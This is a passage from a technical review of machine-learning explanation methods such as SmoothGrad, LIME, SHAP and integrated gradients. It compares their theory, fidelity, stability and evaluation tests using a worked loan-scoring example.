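where m is the smallest of εσ², εσ³/‖x‖, ‖x‖ and 1/σ². The constants C are unspecified, so the formulas show how the numbers grow but not what they are. With δ = 0.05 and everything else fixed, going from 10 features to 1,000 raises SmoothGrad's bound by a factor of less than 2 and C-LIME's by a factor of about 190.

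Part of this gap arises because a single gradient contains the slopes for all d features, while a regression needs at least d + 1 points to determine them. However, both formulas are upper bounds, so comparing them does not show which method is faster on a given model. On the rippled function at width 0.1, SmoothGrad's standard error with 200 samples is about 0.25, five times C-LIME's, because the individual gradients range from −4 to 6. SmoothGrad would need around 5,000 samples to match C-LIME's error with 200.

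Agarwal and colleagues trained a small neural network on each of three datasets: simulated data with 2 features, records of 10,503 Polish companies with 15 features, and 12,330 online shopping sessions with 11 features. They explained every test input with both methods at σ = 1. The average difference between the two explanations shrank as the number of samples grew, and about 100 samples were enough for the explanations to agree on all three datasets.

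On the bankruptcy data, the methods converged faster at smaller widths, even though the bound for C-LIME grows as the width approaches zero. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that this mismatch comes from their worst-case analysis. The bound has to cover models with jumps, whereas the networks they tested were smooth and so nearly linear over small neighbourhoods. Convergence was slower for a less accurate version of the bankruptcy model.

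The experiments confirm the theorem under favourable conditions. None of the models had more than 15 features, far fewer than the number of pixels in a photograph. The neighbourhoods were also wide. In the company and shopping data, each feature had a standard deviation of 1, so a neighbourhood with σ = 1 was as wide as the data.

### How the width filters the model's behaviour

SmoothGrad needs many samples on the rippled function because differentiation amplifies fine variation. Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025) analyse this effect in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* by treating a model as a sum of waves. A wave's frequency here is how rapidly the output oscillates as one pixel's value changes, and does not refer to patterns across the image.

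Differentiation multiplies the height of each wave by its frequency, so a tiny but rapid ripple can dominate the gradient. Averaging over a neighbourhood shrinks rapid waves the most. For a wave sin(kx), the two effects together multiply the height by

k × exp(−k²σ²/2),

which is largest at k = 1/σ. At width 0.1, the factor is 1.0 for k = 1, 6.1 for k = 10 and 0.0002 for k = 50. SmoothGrad at that width responds most strongly to waves about 0.6 units long and almost ignores the ripple, which has k = 50. By the equality theorem, C-LIME filters the model in the same way. Changing the width therefore does more than make a saliency map look smoother or rougher, because it changes which of the model's variations the map reflects.

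Averaging can also cancel effects that matter. For f(x) = x² at x = 0, the slopes on the left and right cancel, so SmoothGrad and C-LIME both return 0 at every width, even though any move away from 0 raises the output. Mehrpanah and colleagues prefer to square the gradients before averaging them, which gives 4σ² in this example.

Squared gradients cannot cancel, so the squared version is not the similar filter they describe. The rippled function is a counterexample, since its average squared gradient at width 0.1 is 13.5, of which 12.5 comes from the ripple. Squaring also removes the sign, so Bob could not tell whether more debt would help or hurt him.

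Mehrpanah and colleagues propose either selecting a width automatically or averaging over many widths, so that users don't have to choose one. Both options make the result more consistent between users, but an average over many widths no longer describes changes of any particular size.

### Eight explainers as local approximations

Han and colleagues show that eight common explainers, including SmoothGrad and C-LIME, all fit a linear function to the model near x and differ only in the neighbourhood they use and the loss (the measure of error) they minimise.

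Some explainers fit a linear function by minimising the squared difference between its outputs and the model's. Others minimise the squared difference between the two functions' gradients, a loss called gradient matching. A linear function has the same gradient w everywhere, so gradient matching finds the w that minimises E[‖∇f(a) − w‖²]. This w is the average of ∇f(a), because the average of a set of vectors has the smallest mean squared distance from them. SmoothGrad computes this average, so it is also a fitted approximation, but fitted to the model's gradients.

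| Explainer | Where it examines the model | What it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | At x, as the limit of a shrinking Gaussian | Slopes |
| SmoothGrad | Over a Gaussian around x | Slopes |
| C-LIME | Over a Gaussian around x | Outputs |
| Gradient times input | At x, as the limit of a shrinking line segment | Slopes |
| Integrated gradients | Along the line from zero to x | Slopes |
| LIME | At copies of x with random features set to zero, weighted by closeness | Outputs |
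| KernelSHAP | At the same kind of copies, weighted differently | Outputs |
| Occlusion | At copies of x with one feature set to zero | Changes in output |

KernelSHAP estimates SHAP values by regression, giving most weight to copies that contain nearly all or nearly none of the features.

Some methods, including Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation, do not fit the framework. Saliency maps that show only absolute values do not fit either, because they cannot reproduce a negative weight. This excludes the maps that Simonyan and colleagues published, but not the gradients used to compute them.

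Han and colleagues compared seven of the methods on a neural network that predicts a country's life expectancy from 20 features. SmoothGrad and the plain gradient gave similar explanations. But integrated gradients and gradient times input gave explanations closer to those of LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion than to those of the plain gradient. On this model, the explanations depended less on whether a method used gradients or sampling than on whether it compared the input with zero or with nearby inputs.

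A linear model shows why. Suppose LIME explains Bob's score, 2 × income − 3 × debt − 1, by setting missing features to zero. There are four possible copies:

| Copy | Score |
|---|---|
| Income 30, debt 20 | −1 |
| Income 30, debt 0 | 59 |
| Income 0, debt 20 | −61 |
| Income 0, debt 0 | −1 |

LIME's surrogate fits these scores perfectly with a constant of −1 and coefficients of 60 for income and −60 for debt. Each coefficient is the model's weight times Bob's value, because switching a feature on raises it from zero to that value. The gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME return the weights themselves, (2, −3). Dividing LIME's coefficients by Bob's 30 and 20 gives the same weights. (LIME's default for tables uses bins instead of zeros, and so gives yet another answer.)

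Han and colleagues recommend choosing a method that can exactly recover a linear model. This favours the gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME for continuous features, and LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion for features that are only present or absent. Switching a continuous feature on and off can miss its effect altogether. For example, sin(πx) is 0 at both x = 0 and x = 1, so LIME would give x a coefficient of zero at x = 1, where the gradient is about −3.1.

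The recommendation is sound for someone who wants to know the effect of changing a feature, but less convincing for someone who wants to know how much the feature contributed compared with its absence. For the second purpose, the correct figure for Bob's income is 60, and a method that returns 2 needs an extra step to produce it.

### How far the no-free-lunch theorem reaches

Under Han and colleagues' no-free-lunch theorem, every explanation has a neighbourhood where it does badly. To prove this, they take any explanation g and find the input, anywhere in the model's domain, where its error is largest. They then construct a neighbourhood by sampling along the straight line from x to that input. The worst error in this neighbourhood is g's worst error overall, which cannot be smaller than the lowest worst-case error that any permitted explanation could achieve.

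The failing neighbourhood may therefore extend far from x. Suppose f(x) = x², the domain runs from −10 to 10, and the explanation is the tangent at x = 3. Its squared error reaches 28,561 at x = −10 but never exceeds 1 between x = 2 and x = 4. The larger error doesn't matter to someone who cares only about changes in x of up to 1.

The theorem does not show that an explanation fails near x, or that two sensible neighbourhoods require different explanations. If the model is linear, the guaranteed error is zero, so the theorem is trivially true.

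Han and colleagues' experiment on the life-expectancy network is more informative about neighbourhoods that people might use. They altered the features that each explanation ranked as least important and measured how much the prediction changed. When they replaced those features with zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient times input did best. When they added Gaussian noise instead, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best. Each group did best on the test that altered features the way its own methods do, so a ranking of explainers depends on how the evaluator alters the input.

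### Why explanations disagree

People who use explainers at work often find that two methods give conflicting accounts of the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at three companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), which gave this problem its name. Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that methods disagreed. The researchers recruited the participants through explainability groups and related mailing lists, so the figures may not represent data scientists in general.

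All but one of the data scientists thought the raw numbers from different methods were not directly comparable. They looked instead at whether the methods agreed on the most important features, their order and their signs. Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into six measures. For example, feature agreement is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common, and rank agreement also requires those features to be in the same positions.

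The researchers then compared six explainers on criminal-justice records, credit applications, news articles and photographs, using models that ranged from logistic regression to neural networks. The explainers often disagreed, whether the data were tables, text or images. In a second study, with another 25 data scientists, most participants used ad hoc rules to choose between conflicting explanations or did not know how to choose.

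These measures can show disagreement even when both explanations are right. In the earlier example of 3x₁ + 0.1x₂, the gradient and gradient times input rank different features first, so their feature agreement for the top feature is zero, although both describe the model exactly.

Han and colleagues attribute disagreement between explainers to differences in neighbourhood and loss. The equality of SmoothGrad and C-LIME shows that matching slopes and matching outputs give the same weights when the neighbourhood is Gaussian and the model has no jumps. In that case, changing the loss can cause disagreement only through sampling error. Sarpong and Commey conclude that it usually makes no sense to ask which of two conflicting explanations is correct without first stating the assumptions behind each.

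*GRANITE* (2026) examines how interactions between features and correlations in the data cause explanations to disagree. For f(x) = x₁x₂ at (1, 1), occlusion gives each feature a score of 1, because removing either one reduces the output from 1 to 0, whereas integrated gradients gives each ½. Some versions of SHAP fill in a missing feature with values that are plausible given the other features, so correlations can lead them to credit a feature that the model never uses.

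*GRANITE* reduces such disagreements by dividing the inputs into regions where interactions or correlations have little influence, and explaining each region separately. For example, the function that equals 2x₂² when x₁ is positive and −x₂² otherwise could be split at x₁ = 0, leaving two regions in which the effect of x₂ no longer depends on x₁. However, agreement alone is weak evidence that explanations are useful. For the function x² around zero, SmoothGrad and C-LIME both assign x no effect, even though the output depends on x.

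Explanations can also conflict because they describe different models. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) separates this problem from disagreement between methods, and studies models of different types that make the same predictions but whose explanations differ. Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) report a similar result in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*. They trained several image networks to predict how authentic people would find AI-generated pictures, and made heatmaps with Grad-CAM, LIME and a masking method. Retraining the same type of network usually produced similar heatmaps. Heatmaps from different types of network generally agreed only weakly, even when the networks predicted people's ratings about equally well. No choice of explainer can remove this kind of disagreement, because the networks may rely on different parts of the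 image.

### Replacing LIME with SmoothGrad

Whether a difference between explainers matters depends on how people use the explanation. *Optimal Robust Recourse with L^p-Bounded Model Change* (Kyaw, Kayastha and Jabbari, 2025) studies recourse, the easiest change an applicant could make to turn a refusal into an approval. The applicant might want advice that still works if the lender slightly updates its model before they reapply. For a neural network, the paper's algorithm first replaces the model near the applicant with a linear approximation from LIME. It then looks for the change with the lowest "price", which combines the size of the change with a penalty for failing to secure approval under the worst permitted update.

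Kyaw and colleagues repeated the experiment with SmoothGrad in place of LIME and concluded that the price barely changed. This holds for their dataset of German credit applicants, where the average price from their algorithm moved by at most 0.04 in all four settings, from starting values between 1.33 and 4.25. On a dataset of small-business loans, SmoothGrad gave a lower average in every setting, and in one the average fell from 1.12 to 0.30. Results on this dataset varied widely, with a reported spread of 1.86 around the LIME figure of 1.12, so the difference may be due to chance.

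LIME and SmoothGrad may have given people in Bob's position different weights even though the costs were similar, because different advice can have the same cost. Still, the German results suggest that an algorithm built on a local linear approximation can sometimes use either method with little effect on its average performance.

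## Fidelity: does the explanation predict what the model does?

Point fidelity, the error at x alone, is a weak test. The all-zero explanation that Plumb and colleagues used as a counterexample passes it, and so does any line that equals f(x) at x, whatever its slope, including the tangent.

A linear explanation of a model with d features has d weights and a constant, and point fidelity places only one condition on these d + 1 numbers. The weights (2, −3) and (−2, 3), with a constant of −1, both give Bob's score of −1, but the second pair has the wrong sign for both features.

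MAPLE's explanations of its own predictions are always exact at x, but they can still be inaccurate nearby. Plumb and colleagues tested them at points drawn from a Gaussian of width 0.1 around x. On the Housing dataset, the root mean squared error was 0.07, compared with 0.238 for LIME explaining the same model. On the Music dataset, it was 0.181, hardly better than LIME's 0.189.

### Error over a neighbourhood

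Neighbourhood fidelity, the average squared error over inputs near x, is a stronger test because a wrong slope produces errors as soon as the input moves away from x. But it favours an explainer fitted to that same neighbourhood. The line fitted to the rippled function at width 0.1 is far more accurate than the tangent at that width, but at width 0.01 it has about 36 times the tangent's error. A result such as "LIME is more faithful than the gradient" therefore means little without the test width, and a fair comparison would set each explainer's width, if it has one, to match the test.

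The test points may also be unlike any real input. Suppose a lender's applicants all owe about 10 thousand euros less than they earn. Its model rejects anyone from a certain district whose income and debt fit this pattern, and scores everyone else by income alone. If test points are generated by varying income and debt independently, most of them will break the pattern. A surrogate fitted to these points would give income a large weight and the district almost none. It would predict the model's output well on other such points, but it would be wrong for every real applicant from that district.

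Sarpong and Commey list such "off-manifold" perturbations, which fall outside the region where real data lie, among the common causes of failure in attribution methods. Testing on real neighbours avoids this problem, but it requires enough neighbours and, like MAPLE, cannot separate the effects of features that always vary together.

### Testing a map of pixels

Plumb and colleagues argued in 2019 that fidelity does not suit images, because a change in a pixel's value means nothing to a person. This is a reasonable argument about what to show people but a weaker one about testing, because a computer can change the pixels and record the output whether or not a person understands the change.

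In the same year, Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues, in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed a measure that works for pixel maps. The user chooses a distribution of perturbations I, each of which is a list of amounts to subtract from the features. With φ for the explanation's list of scores, the infidelity is

INFD(φ, f, x) = E[(I · φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²].

The product I · φ is the drop in output that the explanation predicts, and f(x) − f(x − I) is the actual drop. A lower value is better.

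Yeh and colleagues contrast infidelity with the measure in the MAPLE paper, which compares outputs instead of changes in output. But the two measures are equal for a linear explanation with the correct value at x, because the infidelity of φ is then the neighbourhood fidelity, over the inputs x − I, of the line through f(x) with weights φ. Surrogates A and B from the first section therefore have infidelities of 6.5 and 0.5 under the same one-thousand-euro changes. The two groups really disagree about which perturbations' effects are worth predicting.

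For photographs, Yeh and colleagues remove square patches, because removing scattered pixels loses little information when their neighbours remain. A person can understand the removal of a patch, much as with LIME's superpixels. Yeh and colleagues also try perturbations that move the image towards a baseline with random noise added.

The measure uses the signs and sizes of the map's values, which published saliency maps often discard. Bob's gradient of (2, −3) has an infidelity of zero under one-thousand-euro changes. Taking absolute values, as Simonyan and colleagues did, gives (2, 3) and an infidelity of 18. An all-zero map does better, at 6.5, because the absolute values wrongly predict that more debt raises the score. The map with absolute values can't predict what the model will do, but it may still be useful for finding the features the model responds to most.

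### The explanation with the lowest infidelity

Once someone has chosen the perturbations, the best explanation follows from a formula. Yeh and colleagues write it as

φ* = (E[I Iᵀ])⁻¹ E[I Iᵀ IG(f, x, I)],

where IG(f, x, I) is the average gradient along the straight line from x − I to x. They describe φ* as a combination of integrated gradients and a form of smoothing. The dot product of I with this average gradient is the change in output, so the formula simplifies to

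φ* = (E[I Iᵀ])⁻¹ E[I (f(x) − f(x − I))].

This is a least-squares regression of the changes in output on the perturbations, without a constant. It needs no derivatives. The matrix E[I Iᵀ] must be invertible, so the perturbations must vary in enough different directions.

The review "not bad" shows how the regression works. The classifier gave it 0.8. Deleting "not" lowers the output by 0.7, deleting "bad" lowers it by 0.4, and deleting both lowers it by 0.3. If the three deletions are equally likely, the best scores a for "not" and b for "bad" minimise

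(a − 0.7)² + (b − 0.4)² + (a + b − 0.3)².

The solution is a = 0.43 and b = 0.13. LIME's coefficients differ (0.3 and 0) because its surrogate has a free constant, so it does not have to pass through the original output of 0.8. Even the best scores are wrong by 0.27 on every deletion, because no sum of separate effects can reproduce the interaction between the two words.

Several explainers are optimal for particular perturbations:

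- If the perturbation changes one randomly chosen feature by a small amount, the optimum approaches the plain gradient as that amount shrinks.
- If I comes from a Gaussian centred on zero, the optimum is C-LIME's list of weights, which is also SmoothGrad's when the model has no jumps.
- With a suitable distribution over subsets of features to remove, multiplying the optimum by the input gives SHAP values.

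With only one perturbation, from x to a single baseline, every explanation that satisfies completeness has an infidelity of zero. This makes the test nearly as weak as point fidelity. For example, an applicant with no income and no debt has the same score as Bob, −1, so the all-zero explanation correctly predicts that moving from Bob to that applicant does not change the score.

Yeh and colleagues measured infidelity on handwritten digits with the noisy-baseline perturbations. The plain gradient scored 4.12, SmoothGrad 1.84 and the optimal explanation 0.51. The optimal explanation scores low by construction, because it is fitted to these perturbations. SmoothGrad is not, so its improvement over the plain gradient is more informative.

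They also tested whether low infidelity helps people. Each image showed a bird or a frog in one half and a caption in the other, and each of two models relied on only one of the halves. Sixteen people used explanations to guess which half a model relied on, giving 32 answers for each type of explanation. They were right 28 times with the optimal explanation, but only 15 times with the gradient, 16 with SmoothGrad and 17 with integrated gradients, which is about chance level. However, the optimal explanation minimised infidelity for perturbations that removed one half of the image, which matched the question participants had to answer. The result is good evidence for matching perturbations to the question, but it doesn't support using the same perturbations for a different question.

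### An image detector in 2026

Infidelity can identify maps that predict worse than no explanation. In *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) trained detectors to recognise AI-generated photographs in online product reviews, and asked whether a heatmap could serve as evidence for a detector's verdict. On 184 images, they compared maps from three gradient-based methods with control maps made without using the detector. They fitted a scale factor to each map because the methods use different units.

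| Map | Infidelity |
|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 3.31 |
| Grad-CAM, adapted for vision transformers | 2.14 |
| Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM | 1.22 |
| Control maps | about 1.1 to 1.2 |

All three methods did worse than the controls, although Grad-CAM++ came very close. The controls may be harder to beat than they seem, because every perturbation altered a fifth of the image's cells. A map with similar positive values everywhere therefore predicts roughly the same drop each time, and with the right scale that drop equals the average effect. A gradient-based map does better only if it predicts which alterations have more effect than average.

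Integrated gradients did much better in another test by the same researchers, which blurred regions in the order a map ranked them and recorded the average drop in the detector's score. On 200 photographs with local AI edits, the drop was 0.119 larger for integrated gradients than for a random map (95% interval 0.088 to 0.158), and 0.128 larger for SmoothGrad. Both methods also beat the random map on fully generated images, but no version of Grad-CAM beat it on either set.

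These results are compatible because the deletion test uses only the order of the scores. A map that gives three regions the scores 100, 2 and 1 ranks them correctly if their true effects are 3, 2 and 1, but it predicts those effects badly however the scores are rescaled. The two tests may also have been run on different models, since Kuturin and colleagues do not state which detector they used for infidelity.

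The results depended heavily on the detector, and also on the method of deletion. An earlier detector classified 96 of 100 edited photographs as real, so its output hardly varied, and no map showed an advantage over a random one on those photographs. On the later detector, twelve of seventeen maps showed an advantage. When Kuturin and colleagues replaced regions of the edited photographs with the mean colour instead of blurring them, the estimated advantage of their superpixel maps changed from negative to positive, though with wide uncertainty. They conclude that a ranking of explainers applies only to a particular detector and protocol. A good result for integrated gradients on one detector therefore gives someone contesting a verdict little reason to trust its heatmap from another.

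### What smoothing a map costs

SmoothGrad's lower infidelity on digits seems to conflict with Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*. They argue that smoothing makes a map easier to read at the cost of faithfulness. In their account, a method such as SmoothGrad replaces the model f with a smoother function f̃ and explains that instead. The cost is the "explanation gap",

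G(f, f̃) = ∫ ‖∇f(x) − ∇f̃(x)‖² dx,

taken over the training data. The plain gradient has a gap of zero by definition, because it leaves the model as it is.

The smoother function is usually implicit, so Mehrpanah and colleagues estimate the gap indirectly. They compute a map's expected frequency, which is high when brightness varies rapidly from pixel to pixel, and subtract it from that of the plain gradient's map. On a ReLU network trained on Imagenette, a small collection of photographs, the plain gradient had an expected frequency of 0.390 in the paper's units. The figure was 0.286 for SmoothGrad and 0.293 for Grad-CAM, giving estimated gaps of 0.104 and 0.097. For integrated gradients it was 0.396, close to the plain gradient's.

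The gap measures how far a map departs from the gradient, which is a loss of fidelity only for infinitesimal changes. On the rippled function, averaging the gradient over a neighbourhood of width 0.1 produces a large average gap of 12.5, yet the smoothed slope predicts the effects of changes of size 0.1 far better than the gradient does. Yeh and colleagues found that smoothing improved predictions of the effects of large changes. The two papers are compatible because smoothing loses information about tiny changes but can improve predictions for larger ones.

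The estimate is also a looser measure than the gap itself, because it compares how rapidly two maps vary, not where they are bright. Shifting or rotating a map leaves the estimate unchanged. Mehrpanah and colleagues count this as an advantage, but it means that a map moved from the dog to the sofa would have an estimated gap of zero. The figures are good evidence that SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM remove fine detail from this network's gradients, but they do not measure how well either map predicts the network's outputs.

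### Randomising the model

One way to test a saliency map without predicting outputs is to check whether it depends on what the model has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced the weights of trained image networks with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down. After each step they recomputed the maps and compared them with the originals. In a second test, they trained networks on randomly shuffled labels.

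Maps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed when the model's weights were randomised. Maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals as it works back through the network, stayed much the same even after the upper layers were randomised. They resembled the output of an edge detector, which needs no trained model. A map that stays the same when a classifier's final layers are randomised cannot explain how the classifier tells one class from another.

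The outcome depends on how one compares the maps. Yeh and colleagues randomised only the last layer of a ResNet-50 network and computed rank correlations between the maps from before and after the change.

| Method | Correlation with signs | Correlation of absolute values |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.17 | 0.57 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.10 | 0.62 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.18 | 0.61 |
| Optimum for square patches | 0.13 | 0.28 |

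Every method passes easily when the maps keep their signs, but the gradient looks doubtful when the signs are removed. Part of its apparent insensitivity therefore comes from how the map is displayed.

Yona and Greenfeld, in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), argued that the choice of task confounds the test. If a picture contains only a white digit on a black background, even very different models may respond mostly to the digit, so similar maps need not mean that the explainer ignores the model. On tasks they designed to avoid this, some of the original conclusions did not hold.

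Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) added two objections in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*. First, randomising the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact, and channels with large activations are still likely to contribute strongly to the output, so a correct explanation should change only to a limited extent. Second, uninformative noise scores very well, because a new random map never resembles the old one.

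A pass is therefore almost no evidence of fidelity. A failure is more serious, especially when the map hardly changes on varied photographs, but one has to rule out that the randomised model still responds to the same regions.

### Removing pixels and retraining

Deletion tests grey out the pixels an explanation ranks highest and measure how much the model's score drops. The drop may come from the lost information or from the strange appearance of the altered picture. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues tried to correct this weakness in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2019). Their method, remove and retrain (ROAR), also greys out the highest-ranked pixels in the training images and trains a new model on them. Because the new model has seen grey pixels before, a drop in its accuracy should reflect lost information.

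They applied the method to three large image datasets, removing up to 90% of the pixels. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 had an accuracy of about 77% on intact images. With 90% of the pixels removed at random, its accuracy fell below 1% without retraining, but only to about 64% with retraining. Most of the accuracy lost in the ordinary deletion test was therefore due to the unfamiliar appearance of the images.

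Removing the pixels ranked highest by the gradient, integrated gradients or guided backpropagation hurt the model's performance no more than removing random ones. Ordinary SmoothGrad did not beat random removal either. Only two related methods clearly did, one that averages squared gradients and one that uses the variance of the gradients across noisy copies of the image.

This result suggests that gradient maps are a poor guide to where the information in a photograph lies, but it is less conclusive about fidelity, because ROAR evaluates a retrained model while the explanation concerns the original. Suppose a dataset contains the same measurement twice, as x₁ and x₂, and the original model uses only x₁. A perfect explanation would give x₂ a score of zero. Once x₁ was removed, the retrained model would use x₂ instead and lose no accuracy, so the correct explanation would appear uninformative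 under ROAR. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are often nearly redundant in this way.

Another problem is that the shape of the removed area can reveal the class, as Rong, Leemann and colleagues found in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022). If a map outlines a bird precisely, greying out the bird leaves a bird-shaped hole, and a retrained network can learn to recognise the hole. Good maps could then seem worse than random ones. Rong and colleagues instead fill each gap with values estimated from the surrounding pixels plus a little noise, which makes the hole harder to detect and retraining unnecessary.

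### Adding the same function to every logit

An explanation can also predict the model's output perfectly when that output is the wrong thing to explain. Srinivas and Fleuret (2021) demonstrate this in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*. The softmax function depends only on the differences between logits, so adding any function h(x) to all of them leaves every probability unchanged:

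e^(z_c + h) / Σᵢ e^(zᵢ + h) = e^(z_c) / Σᵢ e^(zᵢ).

The gradient of each logit, however, changes by ∇h(x), which can be anything at all.

Suppose Bob's lender adds 4 × debt to the logits for "approve" and "refuse". The "approve" logit changes from 2 × income − 3 × debt − 1 to 2 × income + debt − 1. Its gradient is now (2, 1), so more debt appears to help Bob. His probability of approval is still 0.27, and more debt would still lower it. The gradient nevertheless has an infidelity of zero, because it describes the new logit exactly.

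The same argument applies to a neighbourhood explainer that explains a single logit, since C-LIME would return the same weights. Explaining the probability, or the difference between two logits, avoids this problem because neither changes when h does. In the example, the difference has the gradient (2, −3) whatever function the lender adds.

Srinivas and Fleuret then ask why logit gradients in ordinary networks look meaningful, given that training does not determine them. They suggest that a network's logits also act as a rough model of what inputs of each class look like. When they trained networks to bring this implicit model closer to the real data, the saliency maps became clearer, and when they pushed it further away, the maps became worse. A recognisable bird in a saliency map may therefore reflect what the network has learned about how birds look, rather than what it uses to distinguish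 them from other animals.

### Suppressor variables

In the work on suppressor variables, the complaint is not that explanations misdescribe the model but that people misread them as describing the world. The noise sensor in the earlier two-sensor example was a suppressor, a feature that helps the model only by removing noise from another feature. Gjølbye and colleagues (2025) give a non-linear example with three sensors,

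x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d, x₃ = d,

where s₁ and s₂ are signals and d is noise. The label depends only on whether the two signals have the same sign. The third sensor records nothing but noise, yet a good classifier needs it to compute (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃), which equals s₁s₂.

The gradient of this product is (s₂, s₁, s₁ − s₂). When s₁ = 2 and s₂ = −1, the gradient is (−1, 2, 3), so the noise sensor gets the largest score. This happens whenever the signals have opposite signs, which is half the time in the example. LIME and KernelSHAP also gave the noise sensor substantial scores, whereas PatternLocal, the paper's own method, reduced that score almost to zero.

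Gjølbye and colleagues also tested PatternLocal, their method, on synthetic images of simple shapes in noise, where they knew which pixels belonged to the shapes. It usually located the shapes better than established methods such as LIME and integrated gradients. However, when the shapes could move and rotate and the noise was correlated between pixels, two simple edge filters, which don't use the classifier, did as well or better. The benchmark therefore measures how well a map finds the informative pixels, which a map can do without describing the model.

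Removing the suppressor from an explanation lowers its fidelity. In the two-sensor example, the model subtracts the second reading from the first. If the noise rises by 1, both readings rise by 1 and the output stays the same. The gradient, (1, −1), predicts this correctly, but PatternLocal's scores of (1, 0) predict a rise of 1.

### What a complete attribution cannot reveal

The strongest theoretical limits on fidelity concern explanations that divide an output among the features. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves these limits for attribution methods that satisfy completeness and linearity. Completeness here means that the scores add up to f(x) − E[f(b)], the output minus its average over a chosen distribution of baselines b. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets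 the score its own function would get alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

Suppose someone sees only the scores at x and has to decide between two hypotheses about how the model behaves near x, for example whether raising a feature raises or lowers the output. Let p₀ be the lowest probability of a correct answer over all models for which the first hypothesis is true, and p₁ the lowest over all models for which the second is true. For any complete and linear method, and any rule for turning scores into answers,

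p₀ + p₁ ≤ 1.

A coin toss gives p₀ = p₁ = ½, so in the worst case the scores are no better than guessing. The theorem requires a moderately rich class of possible models, a condition neural networks easily meet, and baselines that extend beyond the neighbourhood.

Two functions of a single feature illustrate the reason:

- f₁(x) = x
- f₂(x) = 3x up to x = 0.5, and 2 − x from there on

Suppose f₁ and f₂ are functions of a single feature x. Both equal 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, but raising x from 1 increases f₁ and decreases f₂. With a baseline of 0, any method that satisfies completeness must give x a score of 1 at x = 1 for both functions. No rule can therefore predict from the score alone whether raising x will increase or decrease the output.

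Bilodeau and colleagues apply the result to recourse and to checking whether a model is sensitive to spurious features, which it should ignore. In both tasks, SHAP or integrated gradients can give a feature a large positive score whatever the model's local behaviour.

Sarpong and Commey summarise the theorem as showing that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements at once. The theorem instead limits what anyone can infer from the scores of methods that meet its two requirements, as integrated gradients does.

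The theorems do not cover plain gradients, which are not complete. In the example, the gradients at x = 1 are 1 and −1, so they distinguish the two functions. SmoothGrad, C-LIME and LIME are not complete in general either. A method outside the theorems can still be unreliable. A gradient gives only the effect of an infinitesimal change, and Günther and colleagues' result on tiny deviations from a straight line shows that it may indicate little about the effect of a larger change.

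The limits are also worst cases over all the models in a class, so they do not show how often a trained model resembles f₂. A user who knows that the lender's score always rises with income can rule out functions like f₂, which makes a score from integrated gradients informative again.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model to answer it. If Bob wants to know whether an extra two thousand euros of income would be enough, the lender can enter 32 instead of 30. The score rises from −1 to 3, and the lender would approve the loan.

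## Stability: does the explanation survive a small change of input?

An explanation can be unstable in three ways. It can change when the input changes slightly, which the stability measure S records. It can change between runs on the same input, because the explainer draws random samples. It can change when the user picks different settings. Once the user has chosen which output to explain, a plain gradient changes only with the input, while LIME can change in all three ways.

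| Explainer | Changes with the input | Changes between runs | Settings that can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Yes | No | None |
| Integrated gradients | Yes | No | Baseline |
| SmoothGrad, C-LIME | Yes | Yes | Width |
| MAPLE | Yes | Only after retraining the forest | Number of trees, leaf size |
| LIME | Yes | Yes | Width, bins or superpixels, filling for missing parts |

When an explanation changes with the input, the cause may be the model or the explainer. LIME's default bins can make the explanation jump even when the model is linear. In the earlier example, the bins' average incomes were 15, 28, 40 and 65 thousand euros, and Bob's coefficient was −24. If the third bin starts at 34, an applicant who earns just over that has a coefficient of 2 × (40 − 36) = 8, where 36 is the average of the other three bins. The coefficient therefore changes from −24 to 8 between incomes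 of 33.9 and 34.1, although the lender's formula treats both incomes alike and the gradient is 2 for both.

### How curvature makes a gradient unstable

If the input moves by a small step δ, the gradient changes by approximately Hδ, where H is the Hessian. This is exact for a quadratic function. Averaging the squared length of Hδ over a Gaussian neighbourhood of width σ gives the gradient's stability:

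S = σ² tr(H²).

For x² with width 1, S is 4. The tangent's error also depends on tr(H²), so the same curvature makes the tangent a poor predictor of the model's outputs and makes the gradient unstable.

Averaging the gradient, as SmoothGrad does, improves stability when the slope fluctuates within the neighbourhood. For the rippled function x + 0.1 sin(50x) at x = 0 and width 0.1, S is 37.5 for the gradient and below 10⁻⁹ for the gradient averaged over the same width. Averaging doesn't help with a quadratic function, because SmoothGrad then returns the gradient at x whatever the width.

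For functions that are not quadratic, the Hessian approximates the change in gradient only over small steps. The second derivative of the rippled function is zero at x = 0, so σ² tr(H²) wrongly predicts perfect stability there. A quarter of a ripple away, the second derivative is −250. At width 0.01, the formula gives 6.25 and the true value is 4.9. At width 0.1, the formula gives 625, but the true value is only 12.5.

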